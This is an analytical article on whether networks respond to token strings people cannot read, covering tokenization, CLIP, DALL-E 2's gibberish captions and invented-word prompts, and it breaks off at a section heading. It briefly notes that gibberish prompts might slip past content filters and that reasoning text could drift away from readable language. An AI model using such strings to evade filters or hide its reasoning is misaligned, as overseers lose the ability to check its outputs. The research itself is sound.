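# Do deep networks carry information in token patterns that people cannot read?

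## Tokens, encoders and the three claims at issue

Neural networks that process language work on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Training on very large collections of text and pictures determines what each token does inside the network. People read the same text with different habits, which raises the question of whether some patterns of tokens carry information for a network that a human reader cannot find. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, suggested that some do, because the image generator DALL-E 2 responded consistently to gibberish that it had drawn itself.

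A person divides "superbizarre" into "super" and "bizarre" and reads it as negative. BERT, an early language model, receives it in pieces that join part of "bizarre" to "super", which creates an association with "superb". In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) trained BERT to classify such words as positive or negative, once with its usual pieces and once with the words split between prefix and stem. Averaged over 20 trained copies, the model gave the correct label for "superbizarre" a considerably higher probability with the second split. The gain across all the test words from Amazon reviews was modest, with F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, rising from 0.624 to 0.639. The usual split therefore misleads the model slightly, but anyone can look up how it divides a word.

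### From text to numbers

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the network processes it. Most current tokenizers use subword tokenization, which splits text into frequent letter sequences. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted one widely used method, byte pair encoding, from data compression. The method starts from single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these steps as many times as the designer chooses.

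Their toy example has a training text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". From these the method learns four merges, joining "r" to the marker for the end of a word, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the final "r". Given the invented word "lowter", the tokenizer breaks it into letters, applies the merges in order, and passes on three tokens: "low", "t" and the ending "er". The word is nonsense to a reader, but the network receives a common adjective, a stray letter and a common ending, and it has learned something about all three.

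The pieces of a word matter less to a network if the whole word appeared often in its training text. Hofmann and colleagues point out that BERT's tokenizer cuts "mobilize" into "mob", "ili" and "ze", but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, the main part of BERT's training text, so the model can store the meaning of that sequence. "Templatize" becomes "te", "mp", "lat" and "ize" and does not occur there at all, so the model has to compute a meaning from the pieces. The same is true of any invented string. Many ordinary words are also split into pieces. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, compared a list of 189,558 English base words with the vocabularies of 38 models and found that about two thirds of the words were not a single token in any of them.

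The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar lists, and later layers then alter each list according to the neighbouring tokens. Zimmerman and colleagues followed the token "bank" through the 24 layers of the model RoBERTa and found that its embeddings formed groups for the financial bank, the river bank and the databank. For "the", they also found a region associated with vehicles, which is not a dictionary sense of the word. The team interpreted the groups by eye, and their clustering method can produce finer groups than the data contain, so the vehicle region is only a hint of a regularity that people do not use.

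### Captions, pictures and the space between them

Whole texts and whole images can have embeddings too. CLIP is a multimodal model, which means it handles more than one kind of data. It has one encoder for text and one for images, and their embeddings share a single space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text, collected from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152.

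At each training step the encoders process a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs. Each image can be matched with any text in the batch, which gives N² possible pairings, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N correct pairings and lowers it for the other N² − N, which number more than a billion. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

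Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped this approach because the model learned too slowly. The encoder they kept only has to match each caption with its image, without producing readable text, so it can use anything in the caption that helps, whether or not a person would notice it.

An image generator can take its direction from these embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built DALL-E 2 from two further networks. One, the prior, takes the caption with its CLIP text embedding and produces a plausible image embedding. The other, the decoder, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits this embedding remains. In symbols:

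P(picture | caption) = P(picture | image embedding, caption) × P(image embedding | caption)

The text embedding influences the image. When Ramesh and colleagues skipped the prior and gave the decoder a text embedding in place of an image embedding, they still got reasonable pictures, although FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, worsened from 7.99 to 16.55. A string can therefore steer the generator without meaning anything. If its embedding is near those of captions for birds, the pictures will tend to show birds.

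### Reasoning text and what training rewards

Language models also raise the issue in the text they write for their own later use. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model produces one token at a time, using all the previous tokens as input, so the reasoning can affect the answer. It also gives people something to inspect. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue that language should not be a model's internal representation, and they name the loss of auditability as the drawback.

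Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the model receives a fixed reward only if the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as checking the destination and skipping the path. In mathematics, the program compares the answer with the known result, so gibberish that reaches the right number earns the same reward as lucid reasoning.

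Training often penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the training goal as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the reference model's. The only failure of the method it recognises is answers that pass the check without being correct. Language drift, a change during training that moves a model's use of words away from human use, is a different failure. Only the penalty works against it in that formula, and developers choose how strong the penalty is.

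The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over every outcome x. Suppose that one prompt leads a model to answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and that another prompt gives 0.5 for each. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. In the opposite direction it is about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This makes it useful for comparing prompts as well as models, and Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use it in that way: two prompts that produce the same distribution of outputs have a divergence of zero, however different they look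 to a person.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Discussions of "hidden languages" in networks tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The sensitivity claim is that some strings that people cannot read reliably affect a model. The hidden-feature claim is that these effects come from regularities that people do not use, and not merely from recognisable pieces of real words. The code claim, which goes further, is that the model itself produces such strings and uses them to carry information.

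Suppose an image generator draws snow whenever someone types a certain nonsense word. A user looks up the word's tokens and finds two fragments of Finnish words for snowfall. When the user removes those fragments, the snow disappears. The sensitivity claim is true of this model, since the string worked every time even though the user could not read it. But there is no hidden feature, because any Finnish speaker could have explained why the string produced snow.

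A lack of training can also make a model behave oddly. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) studies "glitch" tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training text. They can arise because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset. Including one in the input can garble the output. The model is sensitive to these tokens because of a gap in what it learned, not because it found a regularity that people have missed.

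It is just as easy to imagine a hidden feature without a code. Suppose a picture agency gave its underwater photographs catalogue numbers ending in "7K", and thousands of these numbers ended up in captions. (Radford and colleagues mention a similar case, an older dataset in which many photographs had camera file names for titles.) An encoder trained on these captions could learn to place "7K" near pictures of blue water. Word fragments do not explain this effect, and people do not use the link between "7K" and water, so the hidden-feature claim holds. But there is no code, because the model never writes "7K" and does nothing with it until a person types it in.

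Research on artificial agents that learn to send each other messages offers a useful standard for what counts as a code. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate positive signaling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found that some agents' messages carried information about their next move but had no effect on the other player. In a chain of thought, the sender and the receiver are the same model at different moments. A pattern in the model's output that correlates with its answer carries information in the statistical sense, but to show that the model uses this information, someone has to show that the answer depends on the pattern.

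### Five tests

The sensitivity claim requires at least that the string beat random strings, and this comparison is easy to get wrong. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested separators, short strings such as "Answer:" that stand between a text and the label a model has to supply. Across nine classification tasks and eight models, a randomly drawn separator had a better than 40% chance of beating one that people had written. With GPT-2 Large, one of the smaller models, average accuracy was 50.5% for "Answer:", 46.9% for an unselected random string, and 62.3% for the best of 160 random strings. A string found after thousands of attempts should therefore be compared with the best of thousands of random strings, not a typical one. If it still wins, the effect is more than the luck of a long search, but the comparison doesn't show what causes it.

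Whether the effect survives when recognisable word pieces are removed bears most directly on the hidden-feature claim. If the effect disappears, the pieces probably carried it, though the edit can also change how the remaining letters are tokenised. For example, deleting the "l" from "lowter" replaces the token "low" with "o" and "w". If the effect survives, the result is harder to interpret, because what counts as recognisable depends on the reader and how many languages they know, and a string can resemble real words without containing any. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, obtained pictures of organisms from invented names that resembled Latin species names, and a person with some Latin might have guessed the result.

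Transfer to other models is evidence about where a string's effect comes from. If a string works on several models built by different people, it probably relies on something the models share rather than on an accident in one model's weights. But what they share may well be ordinary word fragments, in which case transfer supports the mundane explanation. A failure to transfer does not settle much either, because the second model may split the string into different tokens, and a code private to one model should fail on the others anyway.

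If such strings combine as words do, and one yields birds and another yields insects, then joining them with "eating" should yield birds eating insects. Success would show that the strings can fill the place of a noun, but not that they have a grammar of their own, because the English word between them supplies the structure, as Millière notes of his own examples. Failure would not by itself show that the strings are unlike words, because image models can also fail to combine real words, so the test needs a control that uses them. Ramesh and colleagues report, for example, that DALL-E 2 had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

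The code claim depends on the remaining question, whether the model performs worse when the strings are removed. Lowe and colleagues define positive listening by a similar comparison, between what an agent does with the message and what it does with a blank in its place. If performance does not change, the model was not using the strings, even if they correlate with something. If performance drops, the cause may not be the loss of their content: extra tokens give a model more steps of computation before it answers, and text with gaps is unlike anything in training. Replacing the strings with an equal number of other tokens helps to separate these possibilities. Even a clear drop does not show what the strings mean. Finding that out requires changing a string in a chosen way and predicting how the answer will change.

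## DALL-E 2's gibberish captions

DALL-E 2 drew convincing pictures of almost any subject, but the writing in them rarely made sense. The Decoder reproduced an example from OpenAI's research in which a sign meant to read "Deep Learning" comes out as "Deinp Lerpt" or "Diep Deep". Subword tokenization explains much of this. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) describes how the tokenizer passes on each token as a number, which holds no information about the token's letters. A generator can still learn some spelling from training pictures that contain words, but the paper found that this works less well than using a text encoder that can access individual characters.

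Daras and Dimakis asked whether the misspelled text was as random as it looked. Through DALL-E 2's public interface, they could enter prompts and see the results but could not examine the network.

### From picture to prompt

The method has three steps. First, the researcher chooses a subject, say vegetables, and asks DALL-E 2 for a picture that should contain writing about it, such as a book with the word "vegetables" on it or two people talking about vegetables, with subtitles. Next, the researcher reads the letters in the picture by eye. Finally, the researcher enters those letters as a new prompt and compares the new pictures with the original subject.

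The best-known example began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". Daras and Dimakis transcribed "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" from the resulting picture. When they used each as a prompt on its own, "Vicootes" produced dishes with vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. Another run of the farmers prompt gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which sometimes produced bugs or other pests. A picture of two whales talking about food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood. They also reported that prompts such as "An image of the word airplane" often lead to gibberish that frequently produces airplanes when used as a prompt.

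The second step leaves room for judgement because the letters in these pictures are distorted. The paper gives its transcription of the whales' caption only tentatively. Daras's web page about the paper gives a shorter version, "Wa ch zod rea", and spells the ending of the bird phrase "-tars" instead of "-tais" in one of the several places it appears. Changing a single letter can alter how the tokenizer splits a string, so the prompt that produced seafood depended partly on how a person read the picture.

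### Combination, style and the failures

If the strings work like nouns, they should fit into longer prompts. Daras and Dimakis joined the bird phrase to the bug phrase with the word "eating", and some but not all of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a generator given something bird-like followed by "eating" may well put an insect in the beak whatever comes next. Reversing the phrases would have been more informative, since few training pictures show bugs eating birds, but the paper reports only the version with the bird phrase first.

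They also asked for the bird phrase in several styles, including a cartoon and a painting. The pictures changed style but still showed something that flies, sometimes an insect. So even their most reliable string covers a broader, vaguer category than the English word "bird".

The researchers reported that the strings were unreliable. The bug phrase produced bugs and pests in about half of the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. Some transcribed strings gave pictures with no evident connection to anything. Finding a dependable string took "a lot of experimentation", in which the researchers varied the prompts, selected parts of the drawn text and tested each for consistency. They did not say how many strings they tried, and *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the number of attempts behind the bird result is also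 missing. The researchers considered whether the strings were misspelled words from other languages, but found no examples. They also warned that gibberish prompts might get past filters for banned content.

### Hilton's variations and the luck of a long search

Daras announced the findings in a Twitter thread that spread widely and quickly drew objections. Benjamin Hilton, whom HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* describes as a research analyst, replied that DALL-E has no secret language. He had tried variations of the prompts, and according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, adding "3D render" to a phrase associated with bugs gave him undersea creatures and rocks. His best guess was that the results were random chance, and his second was that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like a two-part Latin name for some bird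 or bug.

An ordinary noun would keep its meaning when "3D render" is added to the prompt, so Hilton's result counts against treating the bug phrase as a word for bugs. But that phrase was already the weaker of the two, with a stated success rate of one half. Vice reports that the bird phrase on its own always produced birds, which simple chance does not explain.

Less consistent results are harder to judge. If a string produces the expected subject in four of ten images, how strong this evidence is depends on how often an arbitrary string produces the same subject and how many strings the researcher tried before finding this one.

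An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, makes the point. Suppose that a random string produces some given theme, say insects, in 10% of images, and that a researcher generates ten images for each string. If the images are independent, the probability of four or more hits is

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(10−k) ≈ 0.013

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of ten. For one string, chosen in advance, four hits would be fairly good evidence of a real association. But a researcher who tries 100 random strings will find at least one with four or more hits with probability

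1 − (1 − 0.0128)^100 ≈ 0.72

or 72%. Someone who then publishes only the successful string has a striking example and no discovery.

A chance success is even more likely if the researcher doesn't choose the theme in advance. Suppose every image falls under one of ten equally likely themes, and the researcher accepts four hits on any of them. Then ten strings give about a 74% chance of at least one success. Something like this could have happened with the farmers, because people on a farm might plausibly talk about vegetables, birds, pests, weather or tractors.

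Under the same assumptions, chance is a less likely explanation for higher rates. At least one of 100 strings would match or exceed the bug phrase's rate of five hits in ten images only about 15% of the time. Any one string would have a one in ten billion chance of producing birds in all ten images, which is too low for any plausible amount of searching to turn up such a string by luck.

### Why random strings give consistent pictures

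The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that images from the same string are independent. CLIP's text encoder gives a string the same embedding every time, and randomness enters only afterwards, when the prior samples an image embedding and the decoder starts from fresh noise. All ten images therefore depend on the same text embedding. If that embedding happens to lie among those of bird captions, most of the images will show birds, so ten birds in a row may require only one coincidence.

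This is roughly how Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, explained the phenomenon in a thread of his own. He accepted that the bird phrase gives birds and said it was no hoax. But he called the connection with the text in the pictures "spurious". In his account DALL-E 2 assembles letters and parts of letters without enough precision to spell, so its strings somewhat resemble what the prompt asked for but come out differently each time. They are in effect random strings, and a random string can point to a consistent region of the embedding space. (Bach also describes the generator as climbing towards the image that best matches the text. Ramesh and colleagues built it differently, with a decoder that removes noise, but his argument does not depend on this detail.)

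If any string leads to a fairly definite picture, then strings that DALL-E 2 never drew should do so too. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tried one such string, "wltlttf", a garbled paint colour name that a much older neural network had invented. DALL-E 2 produced crisp, easily identifiable pictures of pinecones, a white pumpkin on a keyboard, a tomato sandwich, sushi and two baby birds, among other things. Clear pictures therefore do not distinguish gibberish that DALL-E 2 drew from other gibberish. But the subjects varied widely, whereas "Apoploe vesrreaitais" kept producing the same one, so her example supports the first half of Bach's explanation better than the second.

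Shane also repeated the original method with captions of her own, and the details are more useful than any verdict:

| What she asked for | String she transcribed | What the string produced |
|---|---|---|
| A message in tea leaves | "Te at Ecnge" | Teacups, hillsides of what looks like tea, one stork |
| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | "lramioicss" | Roman ruins, flowers, various foods, one object made of marshmallows |
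| The same | "crammmuts" and "Hamarkys" | Only food |
| A list of common mammals | "cnlomeno" | Domed European landmarks, the Taj Mahal, beans and desserts |
| The same | "Callmas" | Snails, pinecones, a walnut |
| A robot saying something profound about language | "Leotunqualon" | Sea invertebrates |
| The same | "Loclaque" | Plates of food |

Two of the three strings for Lucky Charms, a breakfast cereal, produced only food. This is weak evidence that the strings carry meaning, because food seems to be a common response of DALL-E 2 to strings it has little information about. A string about mammals, a string about language and "wltlttf" also produced food. "Te at Ecnge" mostly produced tea, which is a more specific match, but the string also nearly spells "tea". When Shane repeated the tea-leaf request, the new strings produced energy drinks or plates of food.

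She guessed that the drawn text is not entirely random, but warned that her trials were not systematic. Some strings are jumbled versions of the requested words, which a network may still recognise, as image classifiers recognise a scrambled picture of a flamingo. Others fit the request only because it asked for text of some kind. Her view is closer to Bach's than it first appears, since he also allowed that the strings resemble what the prompt asked for. A misspelling that still works is evidence that the text encoder tolerates misspelling, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has a hidden vocabulary.

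### Bird families in the tokens

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" was far more reliable than Shane's strings, and it is not a misspelling of "bird" or "vegetables". Its tokens may explain why it worked. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that "Apoploe" may split into "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière compared the phrase with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families, which begin with the tokens "apo" and "plo". If CLIP was trained on photographs of these birds with those names in the captions, both tokens may have become associated with birds, and the invented word would then get that association from each of them.

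Many other words start with the same letters, such as "apostle" and "plough". But CLIP's vocabulary probably has single tokens for many common words, so a fragment like "apo" would appear mostly in rare words, many of which are Latin species names. The phrase's form may also help. As Hilton noticed, it has two parts and Latin-like endings, and Millière showed that invented names of this kind can produce images of organisms even when they contain no meaningful fragment.

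Millière suggested that the token account might partly explain the effect. An experimenter could test this fairly easily by replacing "Apoploe" and the second word one at a time, then swapping "apo" and "plo" for other Latin-looking fragments, with a fixed number of images for each version. If birds disappeared only when those fragments did, the explanation would be close to proven. Aaron Snoswell, who assessed the debate in The Conversation, wrote that removing single characters from the gibberish words seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways. He took this as a sign that neither tokens nor "garbage in, garbage out" explains everything. But deleting a letter can change several tokens at once, so one would also expect specific damage if the token account were correct.

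The account is popular, but it covers only one word of one phrase. For the bug phrase, *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* reports a Twitter user's theory that pieces of the phrase might be connected with bugs in about half of their appearances in the training data, but it doesn't identify any such pieces. "Vicootes" has no comparable explanation.

Daras and Dimakis thought their prompts were probably adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that make a network respond in ways people would not expect, and that the embedding of the bird phrase lies close to that of "bird". Their conjecture does not explain why the two embeddings would be close. The phrase could contain familiar fragments, or the encoder could be responding to some regularity that no reader would recognise. Only the second explanation would support the hidden-feature claim.

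### Did the model mean birds when it drew the phrase?

Much of the dispute conflated two questions. The first is whether "Apoploe vesrreaitais" evokes birds when someone types it as a prompt, and it clearly does. The second is whether the string was connected to birds when DALL-E 2 drew it in the farmers' picture. Here, "connected" means that strings drawn in pictures about a subject evoke that subject more often than strings drawn in other pictures do. A strong result on the first question does not support a positive answer to the second.

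The bird phrase is the most reliable one, but it is a poor example of the method that found it, because the caption mentioned vegetables, not birds. If drawn text should reflect its caption, "Vicootes" was a hit, and the bird and bug phrases were misses. Those two counted as hits only under the explanation about farmers and pests, which came after the pictures. Daras and Dimakis said only that drawn text sometimes matches its caption, and they treated the match as an open question. The whale example is better because its caption mentioned food and the string produced pictures of seafood, but they do not report how many such captions failed.

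If a model has a word for something, it should produce that word again when the same situation recurs. Bach said that DALL-E 2 produced new words each time, and the paper supports this to some extent, since Daras and Dimakis got a different phrase by repeating the farmers prompt.

The generator's design gives another reason for doubt. The decoder that Ramesh and colleagues describe produces an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, which two further networks enlarge, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has 20 characters, including the space. If it ran across the full width of the small image in one line, each character would be about three pixels wide, which is hardly enough to tell one letter from another. The exact letters must then come largely from the enlarging networks, which do not receive the caption because Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit in supplying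 it. The version that the public used may have differed from the published design, but if it was similar, much of the spelling came from networks with no direct information about farmers or vegetables.

One good reason to expect some real connection is that CLIP's image encoder responds to writing in pictures. In a known example that Ramesh and colleagues revisited, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" gets a 99.98% probability of being an iPod. Since DALL-E 2 aims for an image embedding that suits the caption, writing the caption's words into the picture may help to reach it. Shane gives a similar reason why such generators scatter versions of "Halifax" over a picture of a Halifax pier. However, this favours the real words, with misspellings as failed attempts at them, and does not favour inventing a substitute such as "Apoploe" for "bird".

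When Ramesh and colleagues passed the embedding of the apple labelled "iPod" to the decoder, it drew apples and never an iPod, even though the label had determined how the image was classified. Once a picture is finished, the letters in it have no further effect on DALL-E 2 unless a person types them in. In the terms Lowe and colleagues use for communicating agents, this is at most positive signaling, with no positive listening, because only the researcher reads the message.

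To test the remaining statistical question fairly, an experimenter could take perhaps 100 captions on different subjects, transcribe a string from a picture generated for each, and generate ten new images from every string. Judges who did not know which caption each set of images came from would then try to match them. The experimenter would also shuffle the strings among the captions and count the matches again. If the true pairs did no better than the shuffled ones, Bach's word "spurious" would be right. If they did better, the experimenter would repeat the comparison without strings that resemble words in their captions. Neither side appears to have run such a test in 2022. Snoswell gave part of the reason: only a small group had access to DALL-E 2, nobody outside OpenAI could look inside it, and people had hand-picked the pictures that circulated.

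### Later image generators

Daras and Dimakis wondered whether Google's generator Imagen had a similar vocabulary, since its text input comes from a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder. The Decoder noted that Imagen was also better at putting text into pictures. This makes the method harder to apply, because a generator that spells "vegetables" correctly produces no gibberish to transcribe.

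A short blog post by the database company Weaviate repeats the farmers prompt on DALL-E 3, this time asking for English subtitles, and reports that the generator still wrote gibberish. Using the gibberish phrase "cagama gur gerano" as a new prompt produced a fantasy creature. The post concludes that the secret language works, but it gives no counts and doesn't compare the phrase with other strings. A fantasy creature also has no clear connection to a conversation about vegetables, and a person asked to illustrate those three words might draw one too. Some commercial systems now rewrite a prompt before the image generator receives it, so the creature may have come from a language model's rewrite of the phrase.

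More careful evidence about unknown words comes from Midjourney. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave it 130 prompts that it was unlikely to have learned, including invented names, distorted words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog vocabulary. They generated four images for each prompt and grouped the results by eye. Ten "default images" recurred across unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They also found that random strings of characters often trigger default images, but excluded these strings from the analysis to focus on prompts that people might really use.

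So an unknown string can give a recognisable and repeatable picture because the generator defaults to something familiar. Simonen and colleagues contrast this with the vocabulary proposed by Daras and Dimakis, which would tie each word to its own picture. In Midjourney, many unrelated strings lead to the same picture, and one string can lead to several. In longer prompts the unknown words contributed little, since any known words tended to determine the picture. Some of the repetition arose because every run in the experiment started from the same random noise. With other starting points, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs.

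The team then looked for the effect in ordinary use by collecting 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from short prompts. Just under 5% fell into clusters of similar images with dissimilar prompts, though none of the ten images from the first experiment appeared among them. Birds are common in Midjourney's default images, so "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may merely have triggered a default of DALL-E 2, although evidence from one model can't settle this for another. Shane's trials are evidence against this explanation, because her arbitrary strings and failed captions mostly produced food and only occasionally a bird.

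A newer study uses the phrase "hidden language" in another sense. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe a picture and DALL-E 3 draw a new one from the description, and repeated the cycle five times, as in the game of telephone. Each first picture contained a pair of everyday concepts, and they recorded how often both were still present in later ones. Of 400 pairs, 246 lost at least one concept along the way. How well a pair survived had almost no correlation (0.046) with the similarity of the two concepts in CLIP's text embeddings, but had a correlation of about 0.5 with how well the same pair survived in systems from two Chinese developers. Those associations may be regularities that people do not use. But the experiment uses descriptions of recognisable concepts and never feeds drawn gibberish back to the generator, so its results have no bearing on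 whether "Vicootes" was ever a word for vegetables.

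## Invented words built from pieces of real ones

The token explanation of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was proposed after the phrase had already produced pictures of birds. A better test is to choose a subject first, then build a meaningless word that should evoke it, and only then look at the pictures. Millière did this with invented words that join parts of real words and with others that only resemble real ones.

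### Birds in four languages

The first method, macaronic prompting, takes its name from an old term for text that mixes languages. Millière's main example combines pieces of four words for "birds": the German "Vögel", the Italian "uccelli", the French "oiseaux" and the Spanish "pájaros". Joining "ucc", "oise", "gel" and "jaros" gives "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. Millière made similar words for bugs ("insekafetti"), rabbits ("coniglapkaninc"), firefighters ("feuerpompbomber") and even exasperation ("exaspenttausacion"). He explains that captions collected from the internet come in many languages, so a model can link foreign word pieces to pictures even if its developers never intended it to be multilingual.

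No single piece has to evoke birds strongly. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each piece has an embedding of length 1, and that its cosine similarity to a shared "bird" direction is only 0.3. The rest of each embedding points in a direction unrelated to the others. If the encoder simply added n such pieces, the similarity of the sum to the bird direction would be

0.3n / √(0.09n² + 0.91n)

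which is 0.3 for one piece and about 0.53 for four. The bird parts add up while the unrelated parts largely fail to reinforce each other. A real text encoder does more than add, but the sum shows how four weak hints can produce a definite picture.

The real words don't have to be cut where the tokenizer divides them. Millière also cut the bird words at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", and found that these worked just as well on DALL-E 2. So the encoder can still use damaged pieces, much as it can handle misspellings.

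He reports consistent results from samples that he did not hand-pick, but he gives no success rates and does not compare his strings with controls, such as four pieces taken from words for unrelated things. Still, he fixed the intended subject in advance, so chance matches are much less likely than in a search through drawn gibberish.

The method also works within one language. DALL-E 2 and a smaller, unrelated generator, DALL-E mini, both responded to "creepooky", "happeerful" and "lovssionate" in descriptions of people. An English speaker can guess what all three mean, and "uccoisegeljaros" is harder only for someone who doesn't know the languages it combines.

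### Words that only look right

Millière's second method, evocative prompting, imitates the general look of a class of words and doesn't need a meaningful piece of any existing word. Besides the Latin-like species names, he tried "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen", which resemble names of medicines. He also invented place names. "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town.

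These strings give much less control than the first kind. A Latin-looking name produces images of some organism, but the user can't choose which. To narrow the result, Millière added English fragments. "Scariosus ferocianensis" gave scorpions and other creepy-crawlies, "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals, and "watosus swimensis" gave aquatic animals. The ending suggests a species and the English part suggests what kind, and a person would read the names the same way.

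The results of the second method are harder to explain by word pieces alone, because the effect persists without any recognisable words. But they do not support the hidden-feature claim, because people use the same regularity. Anyone who has seen a few medicine packets will recognise that "vacyloraxin" looks like a drug name.

### From butterflies to mushrooms

DALL-E mini has a different architecture, different training data and a different tokenizer from DALL-E 2. Some macaronic words worked on both, which suggests that they rely on something the two models learned independently from multilingual captions. The failures are more interesting:

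| String | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "farpapmaripterling" | Butterflies | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| "maripofarterling" | Butterflies | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| "voiscellpajaraux" | Birds | Birds | Houses |
| "eidelucertlagarzard" | Lizards | Lizards | Houses |
| "Beaussoncour" | A French place | A historic French town | Portraits in a 17th-century French style |

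Both butterfly words contain parts of the Italian "farfalla", the Spanish "mariposa" and the German "Schmetterling". The one that failed also has "pap" from the French "papillon", and its pieces are in a different order. Either difference could have contributed to the failure, as could the way the second tokenizer splits the word, but Millière did not separate these possible causes.

Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have produced French-looking houses because it responded to the general style of "voiscellpajaraux" and "eidelucertlagarzard", which look French as a whole, while DALL-E 2 responded to their parts. The same prompt would then have worked as a macaronic word on DALL-E 2 and as an evocative word on DALL-E mini. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the pictures, and an account that allows either reading can explain most outcomes. He also notes that it is difficult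 to predict how a given model will respond.

He also found no clear case of a macaronic word that worked on DALL-E mini but failed on DALL-E 2. He suggests that larger models may learn stronger links between word pieces and images, but comparing only two models that differ in many ways is not enough to test this.

### Nonsense words in Stable Diffusion

Fraser (2026) described a larger experiment in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It used phonesthemes, sound clusters that recur in words of related meaning, such as the "gl" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". Fraser combined ten openings, ten middles and eight endings, discarded real English words and strings with fewer than five or more than nine letters, and kept 200.

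The comparison strings were 100 random pronounceable ones, such as "diwoz", and 50 made only of consonants, such as "nkblq". Four other words had established associations: "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus". "Crungus" is a nonsense word that became famous in 2022 because several image generators drew much the same creature for it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, generated 16 images for each of the 354 strings, 5,664 in all. Fraser computed a CLIP embedding for every image and found its nearest neighbour among the others. The score, Purity@1, is the share of a string's 16 images whose nearest neighbour came from the same string.

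This measure addresses part of the problem that Simonen and colleagues raised with Midjourney's default images. If many strings produced the same stock picture, its nearest neighbours would often belong to other strings, which would lower the scores. However, eight pairs of matching pictures, each pair showing something different, would be enough for a perfect score of 1.0.

The phonestheme strings had a mean score of 0.371, against 0.209 for the pronounceable controls and 0.141 for the consonant strings. The difference between the first two is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00001). If nearest neighbours fell at random, the expected score would be 15/5,663, or about 0.003. Even the consonant strings averaged about fifty times that, although at least half of them scored zero. So some arbitrary strings do point to a fairly definite kind of picture, as Bach argued about DALL-E 2, but many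 do not.

Fraser attributes the gap to sound symbolism, but the groups differ in other ways. The pronounceable controls have only three to five letters, so they are shorter than most of the phonestheme strings, and a longer string may influence the picture more. Joining common English openings, middles and endings also produces whole words such as "crash", "broom" and "groom" inside the phonestheme strings. A fairer control would match these strings in length and number of real words but contain no phonesthemes.

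### Retrieved or constructed

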